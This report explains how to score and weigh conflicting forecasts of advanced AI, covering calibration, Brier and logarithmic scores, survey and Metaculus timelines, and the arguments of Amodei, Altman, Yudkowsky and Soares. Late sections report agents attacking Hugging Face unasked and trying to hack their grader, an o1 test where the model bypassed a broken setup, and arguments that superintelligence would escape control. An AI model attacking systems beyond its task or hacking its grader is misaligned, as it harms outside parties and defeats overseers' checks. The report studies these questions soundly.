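# How Far to Trust Optimistic AI Forecasts When Forecasters Disagree

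## What an AI forecast claims and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions about when computer systems will do most intellectual work as well as people do, and how this will affect the economy, politics and human safety. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers, economists and hobbyists on prediction websites all make them. Some expect rapid progress and abundance, others expect catastrophe, and still others expect decades of ordinary change in which AI spreads much as electricity did. Governments use these predictions to write rules for AI, and companies use them to decide how much to build. No one has a track record of predicting when AI will reach this level, because it has never happened.

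Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI could exist for years before it had an effect that large. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive.

Forecasters set these thresholds differently, and the threshold can matter more than the probability. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on whether "human-machine intelligence parity" will come before 2040, and by 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters had together put the chance at 96%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) agreed with that forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics,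 physics and computer science.

### Three claims in one forecast

People who describe an optimistic AI future usually make three claims: that capable AI will arrive by some date, that it will then change the world quickly and deeply, and that the result will be good. A person can believe any one of these without the others.

A forecast of when AI will arrive can refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, separates the moment when a capability first exists from its wide deployment, and both from the point at which society measurably changes. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Past technologies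 show both long and short gaps. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around it.

Someone can expect drastic change without expecting it soon. They might think AGI is forty years away but that, once it exists, AI systems will take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. They might also dread the result. Forecasters measure the speed of this change in two ways and do not always say which they mean. Sarma and colleagues contrast the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who measures the time from human-level to far superhuman AI, with the researcher Paul Christiano, who looks at economic output. In Christiano's "slow" case, the world economy doubles over four years before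 it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, so even the slow case would be unprecedented.

A claim about outcomes is the easiest to make without also claiming something about dates or speed. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. She could hold that estimate whether she expected AGI in 2030 or in 2090, and whether she expected progress to be fast or slow. People also use the word "techno-optimist" loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than the level at which they would call someone a techno-optimist.

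In this report, an optimistic forecast is a prediction that advanced AI will turn out well for people. A fast forecast is a prediction that advanced AI will come soon, and many fast forecasts are pessimistic.

A forecast that combines several claims is less likely to come true than it sounds. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to AGI by 2035, 50% to rapid change in the following decade if AGI does arrive, and 70% to a good result if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. A reader convinced by the argument for early arrival has accepted only the first estimate.

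### What the numbers mean

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance is stating a degree of belief, meaning how strongly they expect the event given their evidence. The 30% cannot be a frequency, because 2035 will come only once. Someone with a 30% degree of belief should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the event occurs, and to sell the same ticket for anything more. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, but they argue that such a probability is a guess unless data or a tested theory supports it.

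Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The past cases they use to calculate it are called the reference class. A car insurer can start with all drivers in one city and then narrow the class to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. Forecasters have more choice of reference class when an event is unusual. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a forecaster could have counted a Greek exit among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Each class has its own base rate, and the event itself doesn't determine which one is correct.

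A forecast about AI depends heavily on the choice of reference class. A forecaster who groups AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies has several cases to study and will tend to expect slow diffusion. One who groups it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions has two cases, both of which transformed the world. People have also used animal extinctions as a reference class for the risk of human extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these are not evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

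A timeline forecast needs a range as well as a single date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event happens before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it happens after the interval ends or never. Two forecasters could both give 2035 as their median for AGI, one with an interval from 2031 to 2042 and the other with an interval from 2028 to 2080. They would disagree about much of what a planner wants to know, including whether AGI in 2029 is worth preparing for.

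### How scoring works

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability happen. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa uses an illustrative set of 64 forecasts to show how to check calibration.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
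|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The forecasts in the middle of the range match the outcomes well, but those near 0% and 100% are overconfident. Real forecasters are overconfident in the same way. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

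A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Thirty of Kolassa's 64 events happened, so a forecaster who said 47% every time would have been calibrated but would not have shown which events were more likely. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say forecasts should be as concentrated as possible while staying calibrated. A scoring rule combines both qualities in one number.

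The best known is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (p − x)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up the error on both outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2.)

Now suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster says 90% and another says 70%. Their expected scores are

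90% forecast: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

70% forecast: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

A forecaster who says 90% for events that happen 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% for everything. Her misses are rare, but each one scores 0.81, and together they cancel what she gains on the hits. In general, if t is the true chance and p is the forecast, the expected score is t(1 − t) + (p − t)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for misstating the chance. Here it is 0.2², or 0.04, which raises her expected score from the 0.21 she would get by saying 70%.

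The Brier score squares the gap between p and x. As Kolassa notes, scoring the plain gap would reward people for extreme answers that they do not believe. The 70% forecaster could expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while someone who always said 100% could expect a lower, and so better, score of 0.30. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly what she believes, and the Brier score qualifies. Brier designed it with that in mind, since he had seen weather forecasters game the scoring system instead of studying the weather. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that strictly proper rules are so closely connected with belief that in 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage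 used them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

The logarithmic score is the other common rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

The logarithmic score is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes false confidence more heavily. In the example above, the 70% forecaster expects −0.61 and the 90% forecaster expects −0.76, which is worse than the −0.69 from always saying 50%. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast afterward. Kolassa's set contains two such misses, so its logarithmic score is minus infinity even though its Brier score is a respectable 0.199.

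Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. Kolassa breaks the 0.199 down into 0.249 for the difficulty of the questions, minus 0.061 for telling likelier events from less likely ones, plus 0.012 for poor calibration (the sum is slightly off because of rounding). The difficulty term depends only on the questions, so two equally skilled forecasters will get different scores if one answers easier questions. This is why Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing records that cover different situations.

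### Why no forecast of transformative AI has a score

Forecasts can be scored only on resolved questions, those whose answers are now known. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved questions as a basic weakness of AGI forecasting, because AGI would arrive only once and has not arrived yet. Old predictions have passed their dates, but most were made informally, with vague targets, and nobody tracked them systematically, so few can be scored.

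Each year provides a small test of a forecast that spreads probability over many dates. Suppose one person gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2026 and another gave 1%. It did not arrive, so their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, which favours the second forecaster by about a hundredth of a point. Each year without transformative AI worsens the scores of the most confident fast forecasts and barely changes the others.

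A single outcome can refute a forecaster only if they said 0% or 100%. Otherwise, it only shifts how much to trust each forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gave arrival by 2035 a 70% chance, another gave it 30%, and it happens. The outcome was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as probable under the first forecast as under the second, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust them 70 to 30. If they had disagreed in the same way on ten unrelated questions, and seven of the ten events had happened, the ratio would be about 30 to 1.

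A score on a single question can also favor the worse forecaster. In the worked example, the event happens 70% of the time, and whenever it does, the overconfident forecaster scores 0.01 and the accurate one 0.09. The overconfident forecaster therefore has a 70% chance of looking better on any one question. Her mistake shows up only in the average over many questions, and a one-time event gives her only one score. Collecting more forecasts of the same event doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

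Forecasts of very unlikely outcomes are even harder to evaluate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1% and so overstates rare dangers, some of them enormously. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, an evaluator would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, because the two differ on only one event in a hundred and their scores on those events are almost the same. Even an excellent record could therefore be no help in judging whether a forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe should be 1% or one in a million.

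Evaluators can score the same forecasters on shorter-term, more ordinary questions, but it is disputed whether their skill on those questions carries over to questions decades out.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

With a fair die, everyone agrees on the model and the probabilities, and only the result of the throw is unknown. Car insurance is a little less exact. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% or so depending on the choice of past data. That is accurate enough for an insurer, who covers many drivers and sees new claims every year. Both are cases of ordinary risk, where the outcome is uncertain but people can settle on the odds and correct them as results come in.

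Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of the outcomes. Sarma and colleagues apply the term to AGI forecasting. Some timeline models start from the computing power of the human brain, but published estimates of that quantity span orders of magnitude, and a person who begins with a different view of it may find the rest of the calculation irrelevant. More data would shrink the insurer's 20%, but AGI forecasters also dispute which data count. Sarma and colleagues compare this to the state of a science before its practitioners share any standard of evidence.

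Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difference as one of degree, with coin tosses at one end, geopolitics well along and human extinction from AI at the far end. The claims in an AI forecast fall at different points on this scale. Forecasters predicting when advanced AI will arrive can use measured trends in computing power and investment, and can test themselves on earlier milestones such as benchmark results. Those predicting economic change can draw comparisons with past technologies and eventually check their claims against statistics on jobs and output. A forecast is optimistic if it claims that advanced AI will turn out well for people, and for that claim forecasters have no similar series of cases or smaller results to learn from.

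## How far apart the forecasts stand

Forecasts made or revised in 2026 for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to around 2050, and researchers answering one older survey question gave dates after 2100.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides the largest body of expert opinion. It collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), made up of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's AGI dates below come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of April and May 2026. Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who signs up,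 and its dates come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026.

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, contains the group's forecast. Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has long expected slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes both men's numbers.

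| Forecaster | Date | Target | Central estimate | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Oct 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 10% by 2027; 80% interval reaches centuries ahead |
| Same survey | Oct 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP panel | Apr–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | Only if AGI comes before 2100, to which experts give 80% |
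| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Aug 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | First general AI system, with a robotics test | Oct 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | If no one deliberately slows development by much |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Range of the group's own estimates |
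| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Nov 2026 | AIs more competent than any human expert, after an explosion in AI progress | Over 50% before 2029 | Expects superintelligence in 2027 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Nov 2026 | Same | About 20% before 2029 | Median for full automation is 2040 |

The rows are hard to compare directly. LEAP's 2050 date applies only if most panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only at some later date. (This treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both.) Lifland and colleagues assume no large deliberate slowdown, so a reader who accepts their view of the technology but expects governments or companies to impose a slowdown would forecast later dates. The LEAP and Metaculus forecasters also answered months before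 the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates in November.

### How much comes from definitions and wording

The 2023 survey gives the clearest measure of how much a definition can change a forecast, because Grace and colleagues drew all the answers from one pool of researchers. Those researchers put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance on full automation of labor only by 2116, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues defined full automation as the point when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. That wording conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the second target requires economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and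 the two dates should be almost the same. Respondents seem to have pictured something much harder when they read about occupations.

Sarma and colleagues also report that changing how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays fixed. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. A consistent person would describe the same curve either way, but answers to the second question tend to imply later dates. A gap of a few years between two surveys, such as the one between the 2023 survey's 2047 and LEAP's 2050, is therefore very weak evidence that the respondents believe different things.

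Wording can also change what a published number means. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post announcing the panel, pointed out that the Institute had presented one result as a probability, although the question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average expert said 23%. An expert certain that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 77% something slower would give that answer while thinking the rapid scenario had no chance of winning the vote. The Institute has since restored the question's wording in its report.

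Some questions set a number on a published test as the target, which leaves little room for dispute about definitions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public is a real disagreement. The experts expect AI to manage a working day's programming in 2030 but put AGI two decades after that, which shows how demanding their AGI target is.

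One forecaster can hold several of these dates at once, for different milestones. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He separately estimates how much longer it will take before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a median of ten years. Adding the two medians is only approximately valid, but it gives a date in the mid-2040s, so someone could fairly quote Alexander for either 2034 or 2044.

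Much of the spread does not come from differences in definition, though. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its survey about 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for a similar target that also includes physical tasks. The physical tasks and the time between the surveys account for some of the 17-year gap. The AI Futures Project's survey was also open to anyone interested in forecasting AI, and such people may well expect faster progress than a typical researcher.

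### How the dates have moved since 2020

Most forecasts have moved earlier. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recounts that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about 5 years away within five years. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Because the questions were the same in both surveys, wording can't explain these changes.

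Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that the meaning of "long timelines" has also changed. Before ChatGPT, people who called their timelines short expected human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, and many who now argue for long timelines expect the same. Erdil is an example. Ord gives Erdil's median for full automation of remote work as 2045, and by November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts are worded differently, so the five-year shift is approximate.

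Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was about five years away, or around 2030. By July 2026 it was October 2032, so it appears to have moved a couple of years later in about a year. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again. His median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was once 2027, which gave the *AI 2027* scenario its name. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

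*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The date moved partly because METR's measured task lengths were doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), they said their dates had moved only slightly earlier. They also criticised their own method, because nobody knows what task length on METR's test corresponds to replacing a company's engineers.

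The next revision was much larger. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and on 5 November they published an estimate that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical pace. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. Lifland moved his median forecast for when an AI system will outperform the best human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027.

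Others changed their forecasts at the same time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year, if nothing slows down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of these changes but kept his estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

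The jump depends heavily on one METR report, which Lifland and colleagues named as the biggest single influence on their new forecast. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how convincing it is. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends, such as workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027, but only after they had filtered it to match METR's estimate.

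### The disagreement that remains

Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters who accept the same definition and have read the same evidence still disagree substantially, even when they have similar training and work in the same organisation. Erdil and Matthew Barnett were once both at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and its *Disagreements on AGI timelines* records a conversation between them that begins by contrasting their dates. Recent results don't settle who is right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025.

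Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts come closest to being directly comparable, because Patel reports the probability each gives to the same event by the same date. Erdil gives about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Patel says the two agree that this is not a huge difference, and it is modest by the previous section's method. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability is exactly 50% and someone starts out trusting both forecasters equally. She should favor Kokotajlo about 71 to 29 if the event happens before 2029, and Erdil about 62 to 38 if it does not. Their expected dates look much further apart, at 2040 for Erdil and 2027 for Kokotajlo, partly because a modest difference in probability over the next two years can move a median by more than a decade.

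Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to disputes over capability, diffusion and takeoff.

The capability dispute is about whether current methods, with more computing power and data, will reach human-level work or stall first. Alexander, who leans toward the optimists on this point, lists ways he could be wrong. Training data is scarcer at the top of the human range, so progress there might be harder. AI systems might need to keep learning on the job, which their makers can only imitate with written notes. The shortage of computing hardware he expects around 2028 might slow progress more than he thinks.

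In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes the sceptical case by comparing METR's task lengths, and forecasts built on them, with figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. The work inside those companies is messier than METR's tasks, and AI reliably handles much shorter pieces of it. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could manage in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

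Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR's November report is entirely about Anthropic. METR also estimated a doubled pace from scores on well-specified tests, whereas Naam looks at work that nobody has tidied up beforehand. Both could be correct, and the dispute would then be about whether automating AI research is more like passing the tests or doing the messy work.

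Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work within three years of becoming able to do 90% of it, and a 50% chance that it will do so within ten. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable for them, and notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. A firm that adopted computers had to hire an IT department, whereas a capable enough AI could install itself and train the staff. He considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a longer delay.

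Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about takeoff, the speed at which AI improves once it can do AI research. Erdil describes the disputed idea as a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find ways to get more out of a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Better systems then make further improvements faster, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude until something like ten years of progress takes six months. He puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10–20%, because he thinks the evidence is too thin for a higher estimate.

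Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, and today's weaknesses, such as AI systems needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly.

No one has yet observed the conditions that would show which forecast is right. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. Progress depends on both research talent and computing power, and very large numbers of AI researchers would supply far more talent than the available chips could serve. Progress might then stall for lack of hardware or become extremely fast, and Alexander doubts that anyone knows which.

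## The case for a confident forecast

Some people forecast with confidence despite knowing how thin the evidence is, because they think one good argument settles most of the question. Three groups of them have reached conclusions that can't all be true. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expect extremely capable AI within a few years and think it can make the world far better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) would kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did.

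### Fast and good

Amodei defines powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote in October 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and then focused on what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

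His answer depends on how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from more geniuses. Missing data, chaotic systems, laws, habits and physics can hold intelligence back too. Amodei therefore doesn't think powerful AI would transform the world in days. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles, so he doesn't think they would cancel nearly all the benefit.

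He is most confident about biology. He argues that most progress there comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, made at a rate of perhaps one a year. He thinks a shortage of talented researchers limits that rate, so millions of AI scientists could raise it tenfold and produce 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doesn't expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and animal experiments take months no matter how capable the scientist is.

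The argument depends mostly on the claim that talent is the bottleneck, which Amodei supports with examples from history. The same few people often make several of the big discoveries. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Many successful projects began with little money. These examples support the claim, though a scientist with one famous discovery also gets better students and equipment for the next, so repeat success may not be due to talent alone. The factor of ten is a guess, as Amodei admits. With a factor of three, the same reasoning gives 15 to 30 years of progress.

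His predictions about particular diseases are looser. He thinks AI could cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and he notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. So fitting a century of progress at the current rate into a decade would not be enough to reach his figure.

Amodei is less confident about what happens outside the laboratory. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace, and writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He has no clear answer on how people would earn a living once AI does everything better and more cheaply. The essay describes the world "if everything goes right",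 and he does not estimate how likely that is.

Fortune (2023) quoted Amodei's guess that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that, at a conference, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The 2025 figures add up to 100%, which excludes a future in which AI is an ordinary technology. He was answering a question on stage, so he may not have meant to rule that out.

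Amodei is more certain about dates. Ord, writing for Forethought, quotes Amodei's statement from early 2025 that the country of geniuses would exist "almost certainly no later than 2030". In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that it could come in one to two years (Fortune, 2026), and in the same interview he put the chance of it coming within ten years at 90%.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but two developments had changed his mind about the pace. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the work of building its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take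 over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then coordinating the pace among companies in democracies, and then among governments worldwide. He argued that even an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) objects to the way people ask about his odds. He says they imagine a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", when the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. He opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because he believes safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible.

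A risk that depends on choices can still have a probability. Suppose Amodei thought that good choices would lead to a good result 95% of the time and poor choices 50% of the time. He could then reach his 75% by putting the chance of good choices at about 56%. On that reading, his optimism is largely a forecast about politics, which he argues for in much less detail than his claims about biology.

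Altman (2025) expects similar speed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that "the takeoff has started" and that the least likely part of the work, the scientific insight behind systems like GPT-4, is already done. He expects further progress to reinforce itself. AI tools help researchers build better AI, and revenue pays for more data centers, which run more capable systems. Robots might build more robots, and as machines take over the construction of data centers, the cost of intelligence should fall close to the cost of electricity. He expects intelligence and energy to be abundant in the 2030s, and he thinks that with good governance people could then have almost anything else.

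The robots were a thought experiment, but part of Altman's case rested on evidence when he wrote it. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day. He also says scientists told him AI had made them two or three times as productive, but that is a second-hand report of their own impressions.

Altman states no probability, and his good outcome depends on two conditions. Developers must solve the alignment problem, which he describes as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. They must then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He explains why he trusts society to adapt but gives no reason to expect anyone to solve alignment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default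 it clearly would not be.

Altman's tone later changed. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade. Two months later, he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Fast and catastrophic

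Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques. They don't say when it will arrive. A person who drops an ice cube into hot water knows that it will melt without knowing where any molecule will go, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim the same kind of knowledge about where AI development ends. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction in 1983, when he wrote that people could be surer of a coming technological singularity than of the process that would bring it about (recounted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

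Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and no one can read in those numbers what it will do in a new situation.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles.
3. The goals it ends up with will not be the ones its developers intended.
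4. A superintelligence with such goals would use the planet's resources for them, and people could not stop it.
5. Developers get only one try, because a mistake with a superintelligence leaves nobody to correct it.

Few researchers dispute that developers grow AI systems and can't fully explain them. There is also some evidence that these systems pursue goals persistently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which a fault had kept the target computer from starting. The model found another opening, started the target itself and collected the answer. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after their book came out, also fits their argument. In both cases, though, the systems were trying to succeed at the task their developers had set. The incidents are good evidence that AI can ignore limits, but weaker evidence that it will develop strange goals of its own.

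Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution to argue that the goals will go astray. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and the result was a species that likes sweet things, invents sweeteners without calories and uses birth control. An observer who knew only what evolution was selecting for would not have predicted that. But evolution is one case, and nobody was examining the results and correcting them. AI developers can examine a system, change its training and try again, at least while the system is too weak to prevent them.

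Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, called disaster plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's summary. He thinks the pessimists tacitly assume that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike traits from their training text. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they also expect messy goals, but that very few mixtures of strange preferences are best satisfied by a world full of thriving people. The dispute is then about whether an AI would pick up concern for people and keep it as it became far more capable.

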